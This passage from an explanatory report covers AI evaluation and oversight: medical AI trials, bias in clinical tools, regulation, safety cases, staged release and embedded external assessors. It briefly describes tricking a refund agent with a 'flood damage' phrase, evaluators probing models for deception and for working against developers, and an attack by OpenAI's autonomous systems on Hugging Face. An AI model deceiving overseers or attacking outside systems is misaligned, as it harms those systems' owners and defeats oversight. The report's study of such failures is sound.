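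| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed fairly narrowly. They showed that AI-supported reading is not much worse than standard reading and takes little more than half the work. It may also reduce interval cancers, but the evidence was not strong enough to show that it does.

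The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Standard reading would probably have found many of the other extra cancers at the next round, but some might never have harmed anyone. The European panel thinks finding the extra cancers was a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, though some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to matter. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

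The trial is still far better evidence than most AI devices have. Its main weakness is that it tested an old version of the software, Transpara 1.7. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Under the trial's rules, more cancers would now get a second reader. That is probably an improvement, but it is inferred from old images. The trial also used one product in one part of Sweden and did not record ethnicity, so it can't show whether the benefit is equal across ethnic groups.

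### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, added an alarm that predicted which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alarm, which the FDA had not reviewed.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so it missed two thirds of them, and 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the patients it caught. Its score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without was 0.63, where 0.5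 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the alarm before they use it. If so, they also needed to test it, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them. Test results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites discrimination ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

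One fault was that an order for antibiotics raised a patient's score, so the alarm could "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much such clues can inflate a model's measured performance. The alarm's discrimination looked very good, at 0.87, when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but it was 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection in the blood.

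Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own records. The study tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found discrimination between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. Staff still got many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and an alarm catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It will go off for 40 patients with sepsis and about 142 without, so nearly four in five alarms will be false. Nurses who learn this may start to ignore the alarms.

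### Fairness inside medical tools

A device can pass its tests and still work worse for some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through a finger, and dark skin can distort the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed a fairly safe 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. A doctor who trusts the device will miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

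The FDA's 2013 guidance let makers test an oximeter on as few as ten people, only two of whom had to have dark skin. Makers could learn almost nothing from the group's average about how well the device worked on those two. In January 2025 the agency proposed tests on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. The fault was in the device and the small sample, and none of the theorems on fairness prevented anyone from finding it sooner.

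Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the American tool that used health spending as a proxy for need. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% in the model that predicted spending, and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

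The researchers reported this to the tool's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and spending cut the measured bias by 84%. This required no new data or better algorithm, but someone had to notice that the tool was accurately predicting the wrong outcome.

Fixing an AI model's bias at one hospital may not fix it at others. AI models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists can't, and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that the models best at inferring characteristics such as race also had the largest gaps in error rates between groups. Retraining could nearly close these gaps for new patients at the same hospital, with little loss of accuracy. At other hospitals the gaps often reopened,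 and the model that had been fairest at the original hospital was often not the fairest. Models that encoded less information about patients' characteristics tended to be fairer there.

Larger models still have this problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and written reports together. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected. A fairness test before approval is therefore useful, but each hospital also needs to compare error rates across groups of its own patients.

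### Approving changes before they happen

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but software makers want to improve their products every few months. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new review, which gives makers a reason not to fix a known weakness.

Since the end of 2022, American law has let device makers get the FDA's approval for changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without another review. A plan for breast screening software might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as sensitivity stays above 80% and specificity above 95% on images the model has never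 seen, overall and in every age group. A version that also looked for lung cancer would fall outside the plan.

The safeguard depends on the tests, which should hold every update to a fixed standard. If an update only had to match the previous version, quality could slowly decline, as it can with a chain of "equivalent" devices. Makers also need fresh test images. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 of them on the same images has up to a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰).

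Pre-agreed plans suit narrow software better than chatbots, because nobody can list in advance everything a new language model will do differently. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026.

### The UK Commission's plan

Britain has gone furthest in proposing a system built around change. Its counterpart to the FDA, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026.

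The Commission's best-known idea is staged approval, which the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A hospital that has shown it is ready would use a new product under close supervision, and the maker would get full approval only after the product had proved itself there. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life and a public database of safety problems that patients can search. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that makers could get changes approved in advance, as in the United States, and that the MHRA could fine those who break the rules. Contracts would state what the maker and the hospital must each do, so that nurses and doctors don't carry all the responsibility for software they did not choose.

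Two of the proposals address gaps that also exist in the American system. The Commission treats health equity as part of safety and performance, so a tool that works badly for one group would count as less safe. It also found that many makers place their own AI products in the lowest risk class, which lets them start selling with little outside scrutiny. It wants some of these products to face more checks.

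Staged approval resembles the FDA's accelerated approval, which lets companies sell some drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but requires them to confirm the benefit later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals for more than five years. Follow-up trials showed that patients lived longer or better in only 43% of cases, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Staged approval is useful only if the regulator withdraws products that never pass the later tests.

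Monitoring should also cover the people who use the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. If the cause was lost skill, an outage would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never bought the software, and testing only the software would not reveal this.

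The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Sam Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) says draft guidance on changing devices is due in December 2026 and a full plan by spring 2027. The MHRA has also invited companies to join the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing new methods of regulation. This phase will focus on surveillance after approval, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). These are mostly intentions for now, and Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, thinks the real test is whether the National Health Service has the skills and capacity to do the monitoring.

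### Checking the hospital as well as the software

The sepsis alarm showed that the same product can do well in one hospital and badly in another. In the United States, the American College of Radiology is responding to this problem by setting up inspections of departments that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the scheme, announced on December 1, will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will check how each department chooses its software, tests it on site before use, trains staff and monitors performance afterwards. Each department must also keep a list of the AI it uses, including some products that the FDA does not regulate. The College had already run a less formal recognition scheme. Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* quotes one of the College's leaders as saying at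 the time that "even FDA-cleared products must be tested locally".

Even with accreditation, local testing is limited by the small number of cancers each clinic sees. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed about eight cancers per 1,000 women, including interval cancers. At that rate, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would have about 40 cases. If the software's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the clinic would catch 28 of them instead of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would also have to wait up to two years for the missed cancers to appear. A hundred such clinics that pooled their results would catch 2,800 cancers instead of 3,200 and could be almost certain that something had gone wrong. They would need to use the same version of the software and record their results in the same way, and someone would have to pay for the shared records.

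## How a safety argument for an AI system is built

Tests, proofs and monitoring produce evidence about an AI system, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence justifies using it. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

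### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent decides at most 2% of refund requests wrongly". Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if an agent made few mistakes on last year's requests, it should make few next year as long as the requests are similar.

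Writers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that offers only evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack". Readers have to work out for themselves why that evidence should convince them.

A safety case also needs a context, which states who will use the system, for what and under which conditions. Finally, it should list its defeaters, the specific reasons a claim might be false. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends that the writers refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They should also keep refuted defeaters on file, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases, and they consider complacency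 one of the main dangers in using them.

### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), by Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, describes what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturer. The crews and engineers who worked on the Nimrod took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. When officials accepted it, during a PowerPoint presentation, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the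 aircraft. People who already believe a safety case's conclusion have little reason to look for ways it could be wrong, and the inquiry found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Giving someone the job of finding faults in the argument probably matters more than the name.

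### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide refund requests. The agent will handle only orders of $100 or less, from customers writing in any of five languages, and the shop expects 30,000 requests a month. The agent could wrongly pay a refund the shop doesn't owe or refuse one it does, and each mistake would cost the shop or a customer up to $100. The shop's top claim is that uncorrected mistakes will cost it and its customers at most $15,000 in an average month. The table lists the supporting claims.

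| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't refund more than $100 on an order or more than $40,000 a day | A proof about the small program that handles every payment, and a check that the agent has no other way to pay | Someone may later give the agent more access |
| The agent decides at most 2% of requests wrongly | 12 wrong decisions on 1,000 past requests chosen at random | Future requests may differ from past ones |
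| The shop reverses at least 75% of wrong decisions before anyone loses money | Staff planted 400 wrong decisions, and the shop's checks reversed 320 | Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones |

The argument connects these claims to the top claim by multiplication. If the agent gets 2% of 30,000 requests wrong, it makes 600 wrong decisions. The shop reverses 450 of them, and the other 150 cost at most $100 each, so they cost at most $15,000 in total. Both test results support their claims with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble real use.

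That condition is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a customer discovers that the agent approves any request that mentions flood damage, and posts the trick online. Fraudsters could then make 400 false requests for $100 each and take the whole daily limit of $40,000, more than twice what the top claim allows for a month. The shop's checks might not catch these requests, because a story that fools the agent may also fool the person or program that reviews its decisions.

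More tests on old requests would not remove this doubt. The shop could pay people to try to trick the agent before launch. It could also have staff handle all requests from new accounts, which would narrow the context and leave less to prove.

### Adding a claim about fairness

The top claim could be true even if the agent treated Swahili speakers badly, because they might account for only a small part of the total. Requiring the same error rate in every language would not be enough to protect them, because the agent's mistakes might mostly be paying too much in English and refusing valid requests in Swahili.

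The shop could instead claim that, among customers who are owed a refund, the share whom the agent wrongly refuses differs by less than two percentage points between any two languages. The theorems about incompatible kinds of equality don't rule this out, since it makes only one rate equal. The shop should also set a maximum for that rate, or it could meet the claim by wrongly refusing more English speakers.

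The original test provides little evidence for this claim. If only 30 of the 1,000 requests came from Swahili speakers who were owed a refund, and the agent wrongly refused one of them, the true rate of wrong refusals for this group could be as high as 15%. The shop would need a larger test, perhaps with 2,000 valid requests in each language. If the agent wrongly refused 1.0% to 1.8% of them, depending on the language, the shop could make its claim with 95% confidence.

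In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest another check for AI that makes decisions about people: changing only a person's race or gender and comparing the decisions. The shop could similarly translate one request into all five languages, although a translation may not read like a message from a native speaker. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends structured arguments of this kind from safety to ethical goals in general.

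### Putting a number on confidence

A manager deciding whether to launch the agent may ask how likely the top claim is to be true. This differs from how often the agent errs, since the shop could be 95% sure or only 60% sure that the error rate is below 2%.

One way to answer is to add up the doubts. If the shop is 99% sure of the payment limits and 95% sure of each of the other two supporting claims, its doubts are 1%, 5% and 5%. The chance that at least one claim is false is then at most 11%, so the shop can be at least 89% sure that all three are true, even if the doubts are related. If they are independent, multiplying the three confidence levels gives 89.3%.

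In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and being 95% sure of the whole part required being 99.3% sure of each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. A complete safety case is much longer. If it had 100 components, the required confidence in each would be 99.95%, and few people can honestly be that sure of a judgment about what attackers will do next year.

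A second argument for the same claim can help, but it adds little if both depend on fraudsters not finding a trick that works.

The individual estimates are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate some of the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but agreement between models is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because different models often make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to produce, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. For the refund agent, the calculation shows that further work on the payment program could remove at most one percentage point of doubt, so the shop should spend its time on the other claims.

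### Why general-purpose AI is harder

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers establish the safety of a system such as an autopilot. The engineers first describe the aircraft and its surroundings and decide what the autopilot should do. They then list the hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They specify how the software will work only after these steps, and then verify that the finished program meets the requirements.

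According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in the final verification. The failures came earlier, when engineers misjudged what the system had to withstand, as with the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete these early steps. The shop can list the ways a refund can go wrong, but the company that built the model inside the agent can't do this for every use its customers find. It also has no complete specification to check the model against. Any list of failures is provisional because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, developers train models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what the models can do.

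The shop's test results may also go out of date, because many businesses rent a model from a developer that can update it without notice. Misuse is another difference. Trained pilots operate an autopilot and want it to work, while anyone can write to a chatbot, and some people will keep trying until they find a request that makes it do harm.

In many tasks, people also disagree about the right answer, so nobody can count errors. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the AI system with whatever it replaces, using a government system that evaluates tenders as an example. This comparison is practical but has weaknesses. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong seems better than the shop's clerks if they get 3% wrong, but perhaps nobody has measured the clerks' error rate carefully. The clerks' mistakes are also scattered, while an agent can repeat a single mistake thousands of times before anyone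 notices.

Bloomfield and Rushby think businesses that build products on a general-purpose model must do most of the early steps, and the model's developer should study some representative uses in detail. The shop can therefore write a fairly complete safety case for its refund agent, even though nobody can write one for everything the model might do. The shop would still need the developer to promise not to change the model without warning.

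### Guarding a model or trusting it

Engineers normally want an almost complete understanding of any component whose failure could be disastrous, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue for trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with "guards", which are simpler parts that engineers can verify. Examples include the refund agent's payment program and the monitor that takes over from a learned flight controller near a safety limit. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

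Other researchers think that evidence about the model itself can be enough. In an inability argument, a developer tries to show that a model can't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied is of this type. Its main claims are that the model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks or enable new kinds. If these claims are true, they hold wherever people use the model, even if someone downloads it and removes its safeguards.

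Inability arguments can be very strong in other fields. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power reactor, which can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That conclusion follows from physics. For an AI model, the evidence is usually that testers tried to make it do something harmful and failed, and someone with better prompts or tools may succeed later. Developers will also be able to make fewer inability claims as models become more capable.

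But guards can check only what they can detect. The payment program can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't check whether a customer's photo shows a broken vase. A guard that could judge the photo would need AI too, and might make the same mistake as the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that self-driving cars have this problem, because a guard has to recognise other vehicles. They also accept that such systems need evidence about the AI as well. They recommend guards built in different ways, which almost certainly makes a system safer, but add that nobody can say by how much, because the guards' failures may not be independent.

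Whether a safety argument can rely mainly on a simple guard or needs more evidence about the model depends largely on how the system can do harm. If it can do harm only through a payment or a dose of medicine, a simple guard can limit that harm whatever the model does. A chatbot that gives medical advice can do harm through its words, and no simple program can recognise all the dangerous ones, so its developer has to rely more on evidence about the model.

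### What developers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published outlines and templates. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. But when leading developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. System cards contain much of the evidence that a safety case needs, but they seldom connect each result to a claim about a specific use or list the doubts that could undermine that claim. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are closer to safety cases because they argue for a conclusion about particular dangers.

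Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that the company and government frameworks they examined did not mention guards. The frameworks relied on people trying to make the model misbehave and on further training to correct it, and Bloomfield and Rushby compared this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Developers have since put separate filters around some of their strongest models, though many of these filters are also AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby also thought the frameworks focused too much on catastrophes caused by malicious users and too little on small everyday errors repeated on a vast scale.

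Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases focuses on release, when a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base their safety argument on careful decisions throughout design and manufacture. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training, when they can still choose methods that limit what a model learns about weapons, and to maintain it until they retire the model. This would give developers a reason to prevent problems early. But aviation has decades of accident records that show which design methods work, and AI developers have much less evidence of this kind, so careful development can't yet replace much of the testing.

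Keeping a safety case up to date is a lot of work when the model changes every few months. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose software that would add new test results to the safety case automatically, and tools for regulators to check it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that automation may produce consistent, well-written documents that nobody really understands, which would repeat the Nimrod's problem faster. He proposes that each person involved in a decision write down what they understand about the system, its risks and the remaining uncertainty, so that others can question them. The manager who approves the refund agent, for example, should be able to explain how much money the shop could lose on the day a trick spreads online, and who would switch the agent off.

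## Who sets the targets, watches the results and can stop a system

A manager knows least about an AI system's effects when approving it, and by the time the effects are clear, the system may be hard to remove. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Suppose a health ministry replaces its telephone advice line with the medical question-answering system. In the first month the ministry could easily bring back the telephone line, but nobody would know yet whether the system delays cancer diagnoses. After five years the ministry may have good figures on diagnoses, but the line would be hard to reopen because the nurses who staffed it will have other jobs.

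Collingridge recommended favouring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to reverse. The ministry could keep the telephone line open in one region. This would cost money every year, but the ministry could compare the system with the telephone service and return to that service if necessary.

To manage AI in this way, people choose how much failure and inequality they will accept, release the system in stages, monitor it, report incidents, correct faults, and withdraw the system if the corrections don't work. They should then use what they learn to change the levels they accept next time.

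### Who chooses the balance

Developers make most of these choices today. For example, they decide whether to release the version of the medical system that is 90% accurate on average but 70% accurate in its worst language, or the version that is 84% accurate on average and 80% accurate in its worst language. Developers have a commercial reason to favour the users who bring in the most money.

A public authority could set a minimum, and hospitals or ministries could choose among the systems that meet it. If the minimum were 75% in every language, the developer could not offer the first version in its worst language. Speakers of that language would get the second version, or no system if the developer thought the second version wasn't worth building. For people who have no doctor, having no system may be worse than having one that reaches 70%, so the authority should compare any minimum with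 the care people have now.

The voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable. It recommends that organisations state that limit, measure the risks and make someone responsible for switching off a system that performs badly. Two hospitals with different patients can therefore make different choices, but a company can also set a very high limit and still follow the framework.

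The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns some of this into law for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and the triage of emergency patients. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must use data that is representative enough of the people the system will affect, and check it for biases that could harm those people. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The Act sets no numerical levels, so developers first decide what is appropriate, but a regulator can overrule them.

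These high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model.

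### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Suppose the medical system gives dangerous advice once in a million requests, and people recognise and report one in 100 of these cases. On average, 100 people will have received dangerous advice by the time someone reports a case. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one report, since the chance of no report is then 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

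These numbers are the same for a small release and a large one. But a small release produces fewer dangerous answers after the first report, while engineers look for the cause. If each user makes ten requests a day, each day of searching means 10,000 more dangerous answers with a billion users, but only one with 100,000. However, the small release would take about 100 days to produce its first report, and developers often replace their models within months, so they need to look for failures instead of waiting for complaints.

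For example, doctors could check 3,000 random conversations each week. If one seriously wrong answer in 1,000 is acceptable, they should find about three. The ministry could decide in advance to withdraw the latest update whenever they find eight or more. If the error rate stayed at one in 1,000, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 84 weeks. If an update tripled the error rate, the doctors would have a 68% chance of triggering it in the first week and a 90% chance within two.

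At one minute per conversation, this takes 50 hours a week. Detecting the same change in each of thirty languages would take doctors 1,500 hours a week, because the sample for Swahili has to be as large as the sample for English even if far fewer people use the system in it. Equal protection therefore takes much more of doctors' time per user in languages with few users, and a developer that samples in proportion to use will notice problems in those languages last.

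Developers now choose their own stages and do most of the monitoring. They can see what their systems advised a patient, but usually not what happened to the patient afterwards. A hospital that treats a late case of sepsis may never learn that the patient had asked a chatbot first. Linking chatbot and hospital records would reveal more harm but also put more sensitive data at risk.

The first stage begins before public release, because AI companies use new models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does external testing and wants more access,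 so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident supports the argument.

### Outside assessors

Developers have reasons not to publish everything they know about their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it brought six METR employees into its offices and compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

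A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". METR and Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

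The table compares three of these arrangements. Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
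| What the company can withhold | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can still publish | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

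Neither company can suppress conclusions simply because it dislikes them, but both have a lot of control over the evidence. Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the sensitive categories. OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce further access, and it approves the staff Transluce sends.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why inside access matters. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

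METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could speed up other developers. Readers know about the redactions because METR had the right to disclose them, but still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

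OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list, which could discourage employees who think managers are ignoring a problem from speaking up. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

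A more basic objection, made by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, and a company could end both after a critical report.

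Gyges is right that the assessors lack the authority of government bank examiners. A bank can't dismiss those examiners, and the government can order the bank to change what it does. But the assessors can still be useful, since METR has already disagreed in public with the company that let it in. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

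Giving assessors deep access also creates a security risk, because an assessor may be easier to break into than the company. METR reports two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these private arrangements into a profession. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making, and would rate how much confidence readers can have in the result on a four-level scale. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for all leading developers. It recommends level 2, which relies less on the company's own statements, as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could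 rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4.

The proposal would also make an audit's conclusions expire when its assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. A separate body would accredit auditors and could remove those who did poor work. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain work from such a system. To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

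Even good auditors can't help if the audit becomes a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations often carry out safety procedures for their own sake, without checking that they reduce harm. One test of an audit is whether the company ever delays a release or changes a model because of the findings. If a company passes every audit without changing anything, it may be very safe, or its auditors may be asking the wrong questions.

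### Reporting incidents

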